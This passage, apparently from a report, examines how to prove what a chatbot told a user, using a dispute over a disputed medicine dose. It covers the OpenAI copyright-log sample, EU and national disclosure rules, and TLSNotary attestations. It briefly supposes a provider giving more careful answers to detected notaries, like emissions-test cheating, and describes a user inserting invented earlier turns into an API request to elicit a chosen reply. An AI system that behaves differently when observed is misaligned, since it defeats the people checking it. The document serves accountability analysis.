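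Replacing the 20 logs with harmless conversations would hide the change even better, because the total would be correct. The newspapers chose the conversations from a list, so they can notice when one is missing, but they cannot tell whether the text they receive is the original. They could check if OpenAI had published a commitment to each log before the dispute.

Users' deletions can have the same effect without any misconduct by the provider. Suppose users delete 5 percent of their conversations, one in 50,000 deleted conversations contains a copied article, and no other conversation does. ChatGPT then copies an article in one in a million conversations, but a sample without deleted chats would contain no copies, however large it was. Stein's guess about users' motives therefore matters. The preservation order could do little to correct this bias in the sample, which ends in November 2024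 and excludes deleted chats anyway.

Redaction lowers the count more gradually. News stories are full of names, and removing them may break up the runs of words that n-gram matching depends on. If a search can still recognise a share q of the copies after redaction, the expected count falls from 20 to 20q, and the upper bound when nothing turns up rises from 3 to 3/q in 20 million. If q is one tenth, the bound becomes 1.5 per million, so finding nothing would no longer rule out a rate of one per million. The parties could measure q by running the redaction software on conversations known to contain articles and counting how many the search still finds.

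These kinds of damage can hide copies but cannot create them, so any copy the newspapers find is still evidence of copying, while a low count may reflect only the damage. This helps explain the sanction at stake, which Moreno reports could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs. OpenAI needs the sample to show that copying is rare and ordinary use is harmless, and missing or unreadable logs would undermine that conclusion most. The sanction would be reasonable if the newspapers can prove that OpenAI damaged the sample, but not if the company's only fault was a redaction process that the court had relied on to protect users.

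### What it took to get the logs

Stein ruled 20 months after the newspapers' first request, and six months later they were telling the court that the data was defective. They could keep going because they had several law firms, paid experts and a large claim. Most people lack the resources even to read the logs. Reading 20 million logs at about a minute each, the speed Wang estimated for the Times's own entries, would take 325,000 hours, or more than 160 years of full-time work, so the newspapers need software and specialists to use them.

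They also needed OpenAI to have kept the logs. It stored ordinary consumers' chats in the normal course of business, so the dispute was about how many to hand over. A provider that erased everything after 30 days would have had almost no chats from 2023 to give the court. If the man with the heart medicine had used his pharmacy's assistant, his conversation would be outside the sample, which excludes API customers. If he had used ChatGPT directly, a random sample would be very unlikely to include it.

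Disclosure gave the newspapers evidence that they could not have gotten by counting chat logs. In filings that the court made public in September 2026, they quote Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, calling OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for publishers, according to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. Yeni Şafak's *Microsoft staff warned of 'astonishing theft' in OpenAI training* reports that Stein was by then considering motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial.

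The public has learned much less from the logs themselves. They probably contain thousands of conversations about medicines, and a researcher could use them to estimate how often ChatGPT gave dangerous advice. But the protective order allows them to be used only in the copyright litigation. A health regulator that wanted to count those answers would need its own legal power to demand logs, and would probably face many of the same objections from OpenAI.

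## The EU Product Liability Directive and evidence a provider withholds

The newspapers suing OpenAI obtained its logs through US discovery. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) introduces a similar duty to disclose evidence in cases brought by people injured by defective products, and it counts software as a product. CMS, an international law firm, describes this duty as previously unknown in German law. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Member states have until that day to write the rules into their own laws.

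Liability under the directive is strict, so the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. They must prove a defect, their own damage and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not need to have used the product, and an heir can take over the claim.

### Disclosure and the presumption of a defect

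Someone who has only used a chatbot will struggle to prove that it is defective, because the company holds the evidence. Once a lawsuit has begun, Article 9 lets a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must grant the request, but it must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

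If the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut the presumption but bears the burden of proof. The text that the EU's Parliament and Council approved opens with recitals, which explain the articles and guide courts in applying them. Recital 46 describes the presumption as an incentive to comply with disclosure.

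A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recital's example of a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. A model encouraging a user to commit suicide, which is Ramakrishnan's example, might qualify. Advice to double a dose is less obviously a malfunction, since doctors sometimes give the same advice.

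### The disputed dose in court

Suppose the man with the heart medicine lives in the EU and sues the provider in 2027. He may first have to show that the new rules apply. If the chatbot has been on the European market since 2024, the provider can argue that the 1985 directive still governs it, and that directive has no disclosure rule. But under the new directive's recitals, software counts as a new product when an update substantially modifies it, for instance by creating a hazard that the original risk assessment did not foresee. The man may therefore need to know which version answered him and how it differed from earlier ones, and the provider holds that information.

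To make his claim plausible, he can offer his prescription, the hospital's records, his screenshot and his own testimony. He could also ask the chatbot the same question many times and record any answers that recommend doubling the dose. The directive does not define how much evidence he needs. A disputed screenshot might be enough, because at this stage he only has to make his claim plausible, not prove it.

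He can then ask for the log of his conversation, the system prompt, the model version and the provider's internal tests on questions about medicines. He can also ask for documents that do not exist yet, because recital 42 covers those that a defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it has. A court could therefore order the provider to search its logs and report how often the same version told other patients to double a dose. The provider would probably object that this is disproportionate and exposes other people's medical conversations. The court has to weigh those people's interests, and EU data-protection law still applies under the directive. A request for the man's own conversation raises far fewer problems.

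If the provider shows that it needs evidence to defend itself, the court can also order the man to hand over the rest of his chat history or a letter from his doctor. These might show that he had told the chatbot that his doctor had already raised the dose.

The provider may claim that its system prompt and test results are trade secrets. The court has to take that into account, but it can still order disclosure and protect the material by limiting who reads the documents or attends the hearing, or by allowing the other side only redacted copies. A transcript of what the chatbot told the man is hardly a trade secret, so the provider has little reason to withhold it on that ground.

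If the provider refuses anyway, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The man still has to prove that he was injured, which the hospital's records will show, and that the defect caused the injury. Under Article 10, the court presumes causation if he has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, but the text does not make clear whether a presumed defect counts as established. Even if it does, the provider can still deny that the chatbot gave him the dangerous answer, because the presumption of a defect does not establish that his screenshot is authentic.

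The court can also presume the causal link if the man faces excessive difficulties in proving it and shows that it is likely. Under Recital 48, he does not have to explain how the AI system works for this presumption to apply. But the provision covers difficulties that remain "despite the disclosure of evidence", which fits poorly when the defendant has disclosed nothing. A judge might well apply it anyway, since otherwise a provider that refused to disclose anything would be better off than one that cooperated.

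The provider has a few defences left. It can argue that the man was partly at fault for doubling his dose without asking a doctor, which can reduce or eliminate what it owes. It can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It cannot escape liability by warning under the chat box that the chatbot makes mistakes, because under the recitals a warning does not make an unsafe product safe. It also cannot limit its liability through its terms of service or any other contract.

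### What refusing costs the provider

The presumption's effect on the provider's decision depends on what else the log would prove. Suppose the claim is worth €100,000 and the log contains the dangerous answer. The percentages in the table are invented. "The rest" means the injury and its cause, including whether the man received that answer.

| Provider's choice | Chance that the court finds a defect | Chance that he proves the rest | Expected payment |
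|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses the log | 90% | 80% | €72,000 |
| Refuses, with no presumption | 30% | 40% | €12,000 |
| Refuses, and the court presumes a defect | 95% | 40% | €38,000 |
| Refuses, and the court also accepts his account of the chat | 95% | 80% | €76,000 |

Without the presumption, refusing to disclose would save the provider €60,000. The presumption cuts this saving to €34,000, but a provider that cares only about money still has a reason to refuse. Disclosure becomes cheaper only if the judge also believes the man's account of what the chatbot told him. This could realistically happen, since national courts can generally draw conclusions from a party's silence, but the directive does not guarantee it.

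By contrast, a provider whose log shows harmless advice would pay almost nothing if it disclosed the log and about €38,000 if it refused, so it has a financial reason to disclose. Judges will know this and may reasonably suspect that a provider that refuses has a log showing harmful advice. In terms of the deterrence condition, the rule raises the chance that someone proves the harm, without relying on the provider's goodwill.

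A provider might still prefer to lose one case rather than disclose its log. If the log would reveal a fault that injured 500 other people, paying one claimant €100,000 could cost far less than facing the others' claims. The directive leaves penalties for disobeying a disclosure order to national law, so a country that wants to prevent this has to set its own fines or other sanctions.

The directive also helps only people with a claim for compensation. A journalist or researcher cannot use Article 9, and neither can a newspaper whose only loss is financial.

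### Is bad advice a defect or information?

A provider can make the more basic argument that the directive does not cover its chatbot's answers at all. Recital 13 treats software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. But it does not treat information as a product, and it excludes the content of media files and e-books.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had already considered bad health advice under the 1985 directive, in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ* explains that the column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the instructions suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the article did not make the newspaper a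 defective product, so the publisher was not strictly liable.

The court regarded the advice as a service, which the directive did not cover. It also considered whether the bad advice could make the newspaper itself defective, and decided that a defect has to lie in characteristics inherent to the product, as 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) explains. The case note *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered* quotes the court's view that the advice was "unrelated to the printed newspaper". The commentary *Product Liability for Information products?* agrees with the result but not with all of the court's arguments.

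The provider can argue that its case is the same, because the column gave a wrong number for using horseradish and the chatbot gave a wrong number for using a pill. Courthouse News quotes the court's ruling as covering advice that "concerns the use of another physical item", which describes both. An e-book's publisher would not be strictly liable under the directive for recommending 20 milligrams, and the provider can ask why the same sentence should create liability when a chatbot displays it. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* says AI companies might make this argument.

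The man can reply that nobody wrote the sentence before the software produced it. One reason the directive covers software, according to Recital 13, is that it can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot executes by generating text. Under Recital 32, people legitimately expect software and its algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm. This would hardly apply to chatbots if the directive excluded everything they write.

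The recitals also show that a product can include a supply of information. They name live traffic data in a navigation system as a "related service", which counts as a component of the product. MLex suggests that an AI model might fit this category too, and points out that *Krone* concerned a much simpler product. A chatbot generates its own answers, whereas traffic data comes from outside the navigation system. This difference probably helps the man, because it ties the bad advice more closely to the software.

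One way to decide whether a wrong answer is a defect is to ask what someone would have to fix. The newspaper could have corrected its column without changing the paper or how it was printed. To stop a chatbot from recommending double doses, the provider has to change the software, by retraining the model, adding a filter or changing the system prompt. The argument for a defect is therefore stronger when the model composed the answer itself. If the chatbot accurately quoted a medical website that contained a misprint, the software would have worked as intended and the case would be closer to *Krone*.

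Some published views favour liability for harm caused by chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* says the rules cover, for example, a chatbot that induces a user to self-harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) says only that the EU's reforms may allow some victims to sue the makers of therapeutic chatbots. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* expects lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, like those in the United States, to reach European courts. The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether the new directive covers such harm.

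If the advice is only information, the man has no claim to compensation under the directive and cannot use Article 9 to get the log. But the court may need the log to find out whether the model composed the dose itself or copied it from a website. If the court rules on the legal question before ordering disclosure, it could lack the facts it needs.

### How Germany and Italy extend the rule

If the man had used his pharmacy's assistant, he could sue the pharmacy, because a business that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer. He could also sue the provider as the maker of a defective component. If he sued only the pharmacy and it had never stored the conversation, Article 9 wouldn't help him get it, because that article covers only evidence that the defendant has. The directive leaves disclosure by anyone outside the lawsuit to national law.

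Germany's new Product Liability Act, published on 27 October 2026, fills this gap by letting courts order disclosure from suppliers, software companies and public authorities that are not parties to the case, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A German court could therefore order the provider to produce the log in the man's suit against the pharmacy. The provider could refuse more easily than a defendant, because non-parties may withhold trade secrets. If it refused without good reason, it could face penalties, but the court would not presume a defect, because that presumption applies only against a defendant. The man would therefore do better to sue both the pharmacy and the provider.

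The German act also has a procedure for sensitive material such as source code and training data. The court can appoint an independent expert to assess it, and at first only the other side's lawyers see the results. The judge then decides how much of the expert's opinion to admit in the main case. The upper house, the Bundesrat, proposed an explicit ban on fishing expeditions (broad searches for anything that might help), but parliament did not adopt it. Companies will therefore have to rely on the general requirement that disclosure be necessary and proportionate.

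Italy's Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, covers damage from AI systems more generally. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, it applies to both contractual and non-contractual claims, so the man could ask for logs even if a court decided that advice is not a product. But the decree does not create strict liability, and he would still need another legal basis for his claim. He would also have to show a plausible link between the chatbot's output and his injury.

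Italian judges can respond more strongly when a party refuses to disclose evidence. If a party withholds the AI Act documentation that the decree specifies, the judge may treat the facts the claimant alleges as admitted. Those facts could include that the chatbot told him to take 20 milligrams, which the directive's presumption does not cover. If the party withholds other evidence, the judge may draw inferences. It is unclear which rule would apply to an ordinary chatbot's log, because the AI Act does not require one.

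| Law | Who may have to disclose | If a defendant refuses | If someone outside the case refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The parties | Court presumes a defect | Left to national law |
| German act | The parties and others | Court presumes a defect | Possible penalties, no presumption |
| Italian decree | The parties and others | Court may treat alleged facts as admitted, or draw inferences | Fine of €1,500 to €10,000 |

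A €10,000 fine will not worry a large provider, so in Italy too, the man would want the company that holds the log to be a defendant.

### Britain's proposal and the dispute in Brussels

The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not cover chatbots supplied as pure software, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed that product liability law should cover software and AI systems. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) notes that the Commission also asks whether AI models should count as products in their own right. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and a final report should follow late in 2027, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability*. The government would then have to decide whether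 to legislate.

The commission's proposal for cases that are exceptionally hard to prove differs from the EU's. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* explains that the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect and pay damages that start at 50 percent, or contest the defect and take on the burden of rebutting a presumption. If damages were set at 50 percent, and leaving legal costs aside, a provider would do better to contest the defect if it thought its chance of losing was below one half. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) adds that the commission does not propose a presumption of causation, though it asks for views on one. The mechanism depends on how hard the case is to prove, so it might help a claimant even when the provider has no log to withhold.

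The dispute in Brussels is about claims outside product liability. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes the proposal's main rule, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. To use it, the claimant would have had to show that the defendant broke a relevant legal duty, that this probably influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage. Such a rule would help the man most if courts decided that chatbot advice is only information, because he would then have to sue for fault.

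Members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called the withdrawal a mistake and wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That reply is weak for someone trying to prove what a chatbot told him, because the act requires few companies to keep the evidence.

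### Logs that nobody has to keep

The 2024 AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a school place. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on businesses that use the systems.

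Mondaq's summary lists chatbots among the limited-risk systems, which mainly have to be transparent, for instance by telling people that they are talking to a machine. A general chatbot that happens to answer a question about heart medicine would normally fall into this group. An assistant that a pharmacy markets for advice on doses may count as a medical device, which could make it high-risk. Whether anyone has to keep a log can therefore depend on how the provider describes the product's purpose.

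In July 2026 the EU also postponed these duties, to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a log may satisfy Article 12 of the AI Act without containing the words a court needs. The article requires systems to log events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but does not expressly require the full text of every prompt and answer.

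Under Recital 46, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. The recital concerns products that cannot keep records, so it does not clearly cover a provider that deletes properly kept records too soon.

The logs may also be deleted before the man's time to sue runs out. He has three years, counted from when he knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Logs kept for six months would be enough if he sued promptly, but not if he waited two years. The directive doesn't require anyone to preserve evidence before a lawsuit, and its disclosure rule applies only once he has sued.

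If the provider deleted the conversation on its normal schedule before then, it has not refused to disclose a log, so the presumption for withheld evidence would not apply. The man could still argue that proving the defect is excessively difficult, but he would have to show that the chatbot was probably defective, perhaps by testing it. If the provider had since replaced the model, he might be unable to test it and have only his screenshot as evidence.

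## How TLSNotary proves what a server sent without the server's help

Once the provider has deleted the man's conversation, no court can order it to hand over the log. He would not have needed the log if a witness had taken part in the conversation. TLSNotary is free software that adds such a witness to an ordinary web connection, without any help from the website. The Privacy Stewards of Ethereum (PSE), a research lab of the foundation behind the Ethereum blockchain, develops it. TLSNotary's *Introduction* lists uses such as proving that a bank transfer arrived and that a website showed certain content on a certain date.

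### Why a recording of the connection proves nothing

A browser and a website protect their traffic with TLS, the encryption behind web addresses that begin with https. The connection starts with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity with a digital signature and the two sides agree on shared secret keys. Each side then encrypts what it sends and adds an authentication tag, a short checksum that only someone with the key can compute. If an attacker changes a word in transit, the tag no longer matches and the browser rejects the message.

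The man can trust the tag because only he and the server have the key, and he knows that he did not write the answer himself. A judge does not know that, and the man could change "10 milligrams" to "20 milligrams", encrypt the new sentence and compute a valid tag for it. *The zk in zkTLS* (Malolan, 2024) describes a user who shows a friend an encrypted message and the key that opens it. This proves nothing to the friend, because the user could have encrypted the message himself. The server's signature does not help either, because it covers the handshake but not the answer.

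Software developers have the same problem. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks for a public way to verify the API's answers, because other people otherwise have to trust whoever supplies a copy.

### How the witness takes part

TLSNotary fixes this by making sure that the user does not have the whole key while the answer is arriving. Suppose the man had used it when he asked about his medicine, with an outside organisation as the notary. The session would have gone like this:

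1. His computer contacts the chatbot's server and, separately, the notary. During the handshake, his computer and the notary work out the session key so that each holds only a share of it.
2. They encrypt his question together, and his computer sends it to the server.
3. The server sends back the encrypted answer, and his computer commits to it while he still has only his share of the key.
4. He then obtains the rest of the key and reads the answer.
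5. The notary signs an attestation that it took part in a real TLS session, with commitments to the server's identity and to what the two sides exchanged.
6. Later, he gives a court the attestation and the parts of the conversation that he wants to reveal.

If the key were the single digit 7, the man's share might be 9 and the notary's 8, which add up to 17, whose last digit is the key. Someone who knows only the 9 learns nothing about the key, because it could still be any digit from 0 to 9. Real keys are far longer, and the two computers never add their shares together during the session. They use secure multi-party computation, a set of methods that let several computers calculate a result from their secrets without showing them to one another.

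The order of the third and fourth steps prevents forgery. Once the man has the whole key, he can produce a valid tag for any sentence, but by then he has committed to the encrypted answer that arrived, and a forged answer would not match it. But this order may make him wait for the complete answer before he can read any of it, whereas a chatbot normally displays its words as it writes them.

According to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the notary can see when the session took place, how long the requests and responses were, how many round trips there were and which type of encryption the connection used. It doesn't see the text or learn which website the user visited. The user later reveals the server's name and the handshake data, and a court can check these against the server's certificate as a browser does.

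The user also needs to hide parts of the request, because it usually contains a login cookie or a password-like token. TLSNotary uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. They prove that the revealed text matches what the user committed to during the session.

The project is more than ten years old, according to TLSNotary (2025), but the current version draws heavily on a later academic design. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-way handshake between a user, a verifier and a web server. The paper presents it as the first such scheme for modern versions of TLS that needs neither special hardware nor changes to the server. In tests, the handshake took 2.85 seconds, the query took 2.52 seconds, and the zero-knowledge proofs for the sample applications took between 3 and 13 seconds. PSE's team rebuilt TLSNotary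 from scratch in 2022 to put these ideas into practice, and has archived the older versions because of a security vulnerability.

### Proxy mode and the cost of a session

For the joint calculation, the user's computer has to upload about 30 MB to the notary before the handshake even begins. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes an alternative that requires less data, in which the user keeps the whole key and the witness forwards the encrypted traffic between user and server, keeping a copy of all of it. Afterwards the user proves, in zero knowledge, that his key comes from the handshake the witness saw. The witness also checks the server's tags on the recorded traffic. The user cannot substitute a forged answer, because the witness already has the encrypted original.

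Proxy mode relies on the network between the witness and the server. An attacker who controls that part of the network could redirect the connection to a fake server. That is hard to do, but the default mode doesn't have this weakness.

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares the two modes for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response (roughly 350 words of English). TLSNotary's developers ran the benchmarks themselves on simulated connections, using connection speeds from their *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026).

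| Connection | Default mode, as an app | Default mode, in a browser | Proxy mode, as an app | Proxy mode, in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, 20 Mbps | 14.5 s | 15.5 s | 1.6 s | 2.0 s |
| 5G mobile, 30 Mbps | 10.4 s | 11.4 s | 1.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Fibre, 100 Mbps | 3.6 s | 4.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.4 s |

On a slow 5 Mbps connection, the upload alone takes about 52 seconds in the default mode. Most people would accept that delay for a question about their heart medicine, but not for every chatbot question, and they rarely know in advance which answer will matter.

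Proving a long answer takes little more time than proving a short one if the user reveals all of it. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) found that the time hardly changed between a 1 KB and a 51 KB response, because the user can give the witness the key for traffic from the server. Hiding even one byte of a 51 KB response adds about 3 seconds.

### Whom the proof convinces

Only the witness can be sure that the man did not forge the answer. A judge who was not the witness cannot be sure, because the man and the witness together hold the whole key and could invent a session that an outsider could not tell from a real one. Cryptographers call a proof that convinces only the party who verified it a designated-verifier proof. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* states that every current protocol of this kind has the same limit.

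A judge will almost never be present when a chatbot gives bad advice, so the court will usually have to rely on a notary's signature. Anyone can check that the signature is valid, but the court must also trust the notary to be honest and to keep its signing key secure. This is still better evidence than a screenshot from the man, who has a stake in the case. A notary run by a university or a consumer organisation need not have one, and the court can question its staff.

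A court can also require several notaries to agree. Suppose a forger has a 5 percent chance of corrupting any one notary. If three notaries must all sign, the forger's chance falls to 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If two out of three are enough, so that one can be offline, the chance is about one in 140. Both figures assume the notaries are independent, but three notaries that run the same faulty software could all fail together.

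Using several notaries is harder with chatbots than with bank accounts. A notary can vouch only for a session it took part in, and TLSNotary's developers say that splitting the notary's role among several parties is not yet practical, so using three notaries normally requires three sessions. A chatbot may answer the same question differently in each session, whereas a bank will show the same balance.

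The man could get around this if the service saves his conversations. He would ask his question once, then open the saved conversation three times, each time with a different notary. All three notaries would vouch for the same stored text.

### Adding a witness afterwards

If the man asked his question alone in March, nobody can produce an attestation in April of what the server sent him then.

However, he could open the saved conversation in April with a notary present. The attestation would show that the provider's server was displaying the advice to take 20 milligrams at that time, in a conversation in his account. The provider could dispute what this proves, but if it denied that its chatbot gave the dangerous advice, it would have to explain why its own server displayed it. The man could not have edited this text on his own computer, as he could an exported file, and the evidence would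 survive the deletion of the conversation, which a shared link would not. The developer who posted the feature request could do something similar, since OpenAI's API lets an authorised account retrieve stored responses.

This only works while the provider keeps the conversation and lets the user see it, so it would help someone who acts while still in the hospital more than someone who waits two years to sue. If the service lets users edit earlier messages, the saved version may also differ from what the man originally typed.

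### Hidden context and invented turns

An attestation identifies the server that sent the data, so it proves less when a user reaches the model provider through another business. If the user talks to a pharmacy's assistant, the notary can attest only to what the pharmacy's server sent. To prove what it received from the provider, the pharmacy would need a notary for its own connection to the provider.

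Even a direct connection to the provider doesn't reveal which model wrote the answer. If the response includes a model's name, the attestation proves that the server sent that name, but not that the name is correct. EthSystems' *zk-TLS* notes that if a server sends false data, the notarised transcript is technically valid but its content is wrong. Identifying the model takes other methods, such as statistical tests of its answers.

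The provider's system prompt is usually not sent over the user's connection, so the notary cannot record it. The same is true of anything the chatbot has stored from earlier conversations, unless the user also opens the page that lists those memories.

An API creates a further problem because the user may supply the conversation so far. A language model does not remember previous questions by itself, so a program that uses an API commonly resends the whole conversation with each new question, including the model's earlier answers, and it can change them. A dishonest user could insert an invented answer stating that the patient's cardiologist has approved 20 milligrams. When the user then asks how much to take, the model may well reply "20 milligrams", and the attestation would be valid because the server did send that reply.

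A court should therefore insist on seeing the entire request except the login details. It could then judge the reply in light of the invented approval, but it still could not tell whether the model had written the earlier answer or the user had made it up. To settle that, the user needs an attestation for every turn, so the court can check whether each answer in a later request matches the one the server sent earlier.

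This can require large uploads in the default mode, since each request is longer than the last. In their FAQ, the developers forecast that a session in 2025 would upload 25 MB plus 10 MB for every KB the user sends. That implies 35 MB for a 1 KB request, close to the 30 MB they measured in 2026. At the forecast rate, a 50 KB request would need 525 MB, which would take three and a half minutes to upload on the 20 Mbps connection. If a conversation grew to that length over 20 equal turns, notarising every turn would require nearly 6 GB of uploads. Proxy mode would avoid most of the uploading.

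Zhang and colleagues warn that selective disclosure lets a user mislead by quoting out of context, since the same words can mean different things in different parts of a response. If a chatbot writes "do not take 20 milligrams without asking your doctor", a user could reveal only "take 20 milligrams", which is a genuine part of the answer. In their design, the verifier fixes a template for the request in advance, with a blank only for the secret part, and the user proves that the real request followed it. For a chatbot, the template could contain the full conversation and all the settings, and leave only the login key blank.

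### What a user's own signature proves

A user could sign the conversation with his own key instead of using a notary. His software would sign each question and each answer as it appeared, and include the previous signature in the next text it signed. If someone later changed, removed or reordered a turn, the chain of signatures would no longer verify.

This shows that the text has not changed since the holder of the key signed it. It doesn't show where the text came from, because the man can sign an invented answer as easily as a real one. He can also throw away the chain and sign a different version from the beginning. Destroying the key after the conversation would stop him from altering that chain, but he could still start a new one with a new key. To rule this out, he would have to leave the last signature with a lawyer, as he could with the hash of an exported chat.

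Signatures like these are more useful when someone other than the user holds the key. If the pharmacy's software signed every turn, the customer could not alter the conversation or add invented turns to a request without the pharmacy noticing. AlekBlom, in *Your AI Chatbot Said What?*, describes IOProof, a program that sits between a business and an AI provider's API and attests to each exchange. A pharmacy that ran such a program would be vouching only for itself, because binding the provider requires the provider's own signature.

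### Trying until the model gives a bad answer

Suppose a chatbot recommends a double dose once in every 1,000 times someone asks a certain question. A person who wants to embarrass the provider can ask 1,000 times, using a notary each time, and publish only the worst answer. They have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting at least one bad answer. The attestation would be genuine, but readers would probably assume that the chatbot often answers this way.

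The table shows how little time this takes, using benchmark times for an app on a fibre connection and excluding the model's writing time.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one bad answer | Time in default mode | Time in proxy mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 hour | 17 minutes |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 hours | 50 minutes |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 hours | 83 minutes |

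The user can also select among questions. He could try hundreds of wordings without a notary until he finds one that usually produces the bad answer, then bring in the notary for a single attempt, and the attestation would not show the earlier attempts.

A participant in *Any way to prove API returns to 3rd parties?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, recognised the problem and suggested a live stream at a set time, because nobody can control the outcome of a single attempt. This prevents someone from discarding failed attempts, but one attempt provides almost no evidence about a one-in-1,000 risk.

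A better remedy is to register the plan in advance, as the organisers of medical trials do. A researcher could publish the exact prompt, the settings, the number of attempts, the start time, the name of the notary and the rule for deciding which answers count as dangerous. The notary would number its attestations so that a missing one would be obvious, and the researcher would publish all of them. If one answer in 1,000 recommended a double dose, readers could estimate the true rate at one in 1,000, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from about one in 40,000 to one in 180.

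Naming the notary stops the researcher from running the same test with five notaries and publishing the most striking result. The plan doesn't have to forbid earlier experiments, since finding a dangerous prompt is useful, but the rate would apply only to that prompt, not to everything patients ask. A researcher who wants the rate across patients' questions would have to draw the prompts at random from questions real patients have asked.

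Selection matters much less for the man in hospital. He claims that the chatbot gave him one answer and that he acted on it, which can be true even if the chatbot answers correctly 999 times out of 1,000. An attestation dated before he collapsed would be strong evidence for his claim, but one dated a week later, from a fresh conversation, might show an answer that took many attempts to get.

### Use on chatbots, and how a provider could block it

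Researchers have tried this method on commercial models. *VET Your Agent* (2025) reports about 3 seconds per message with a small model from Mistral. The paper also describes a trading agent that used web proofs to show that its decisions came from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Calls with a notary took about three times as long as direct ones, and the extra time depended mainly on transcript length and the location of the computers, not on model size.

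Everyday use of such proofs on chatbots seems to be rare. Reclaim Protocol, a company that sells proofs of web data, lists a ready-made proof for ChatGPT, but it covers the user's email address and stored memories, not the answers. The memories could still help show what else shaped an answer. TLSNotary published its first beta release on 14 November 2026, and its developers say people already use the software in real applications. No court appears to have ruled on a notarised chatbot answer.

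Slow proofs can also drive users away. TLSNotary reports that Peer, a service for exchanging money and cryptocurrency and a prominent user of this kind of proof, has moved its payment checks to a secure chip environment. This cut the time from about thirty seconds to under one, but Peer's users now have to trust the chip, its maker and the company's software.

In proxy mode, the server sees the notary's internet address instead of the user's, so a provider could block known notaries or give them more careful answers, much as Volkswagen's cars emitted less pollution during tests. The default mode reduces this risk because the user's computer contacts the server and the connection looks ordinary, although the FAQ warns that statistical analysis of the connection's timing might reveal the use of a notary.

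The provider could also stop accepting TLS 1.2, the only version that TLSNotary supports. It might do this purely for security, since TLS 1.3 is newer, but notarised sessions would still fail. PSE's roadmap lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused. The obstacle can be overcome, because Zhang and colleagues designed DECO to work with both versions.

Finally, a provider could ban notarised sessions in its terms of service. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can export data without a website's approval or knowledge, and that this raises legal questions. They also note that EU data-protection law recognises a right to move one's data elsewhere, which a user could cite against such a ban. A provider might close the account of someone who broke the ban, but that person's existing attestations would remain valid.

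## Receipts signed by the provider

The man would not have needed a notary if the provider had signed its answer. A provider could send every user a receipt, a short signed record of what the user sent, what the model answered, which model it was and when it answered.

### The simplest receipt

In the simplest design, the provider hashes the question and the answer, adds the model's name, the time and a request number, and signs all of it with its secret key. It publishes the matching public key under its own domain, where anyone can look it up.

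The man would keep his question, the answer and the receipt. If he sued, the court would use the parts of the receipt like this:

| Part of the receipt | What the court does with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the question | Hashes the man's saved question and compares |
| Hash of the answer | Hashes his saved answer and compares |
| Model's name | Treats it as the provider's claim |
| Time | Checks that it comes before his collapse |
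| Request number | Asks the provider for the matching entry in its log |
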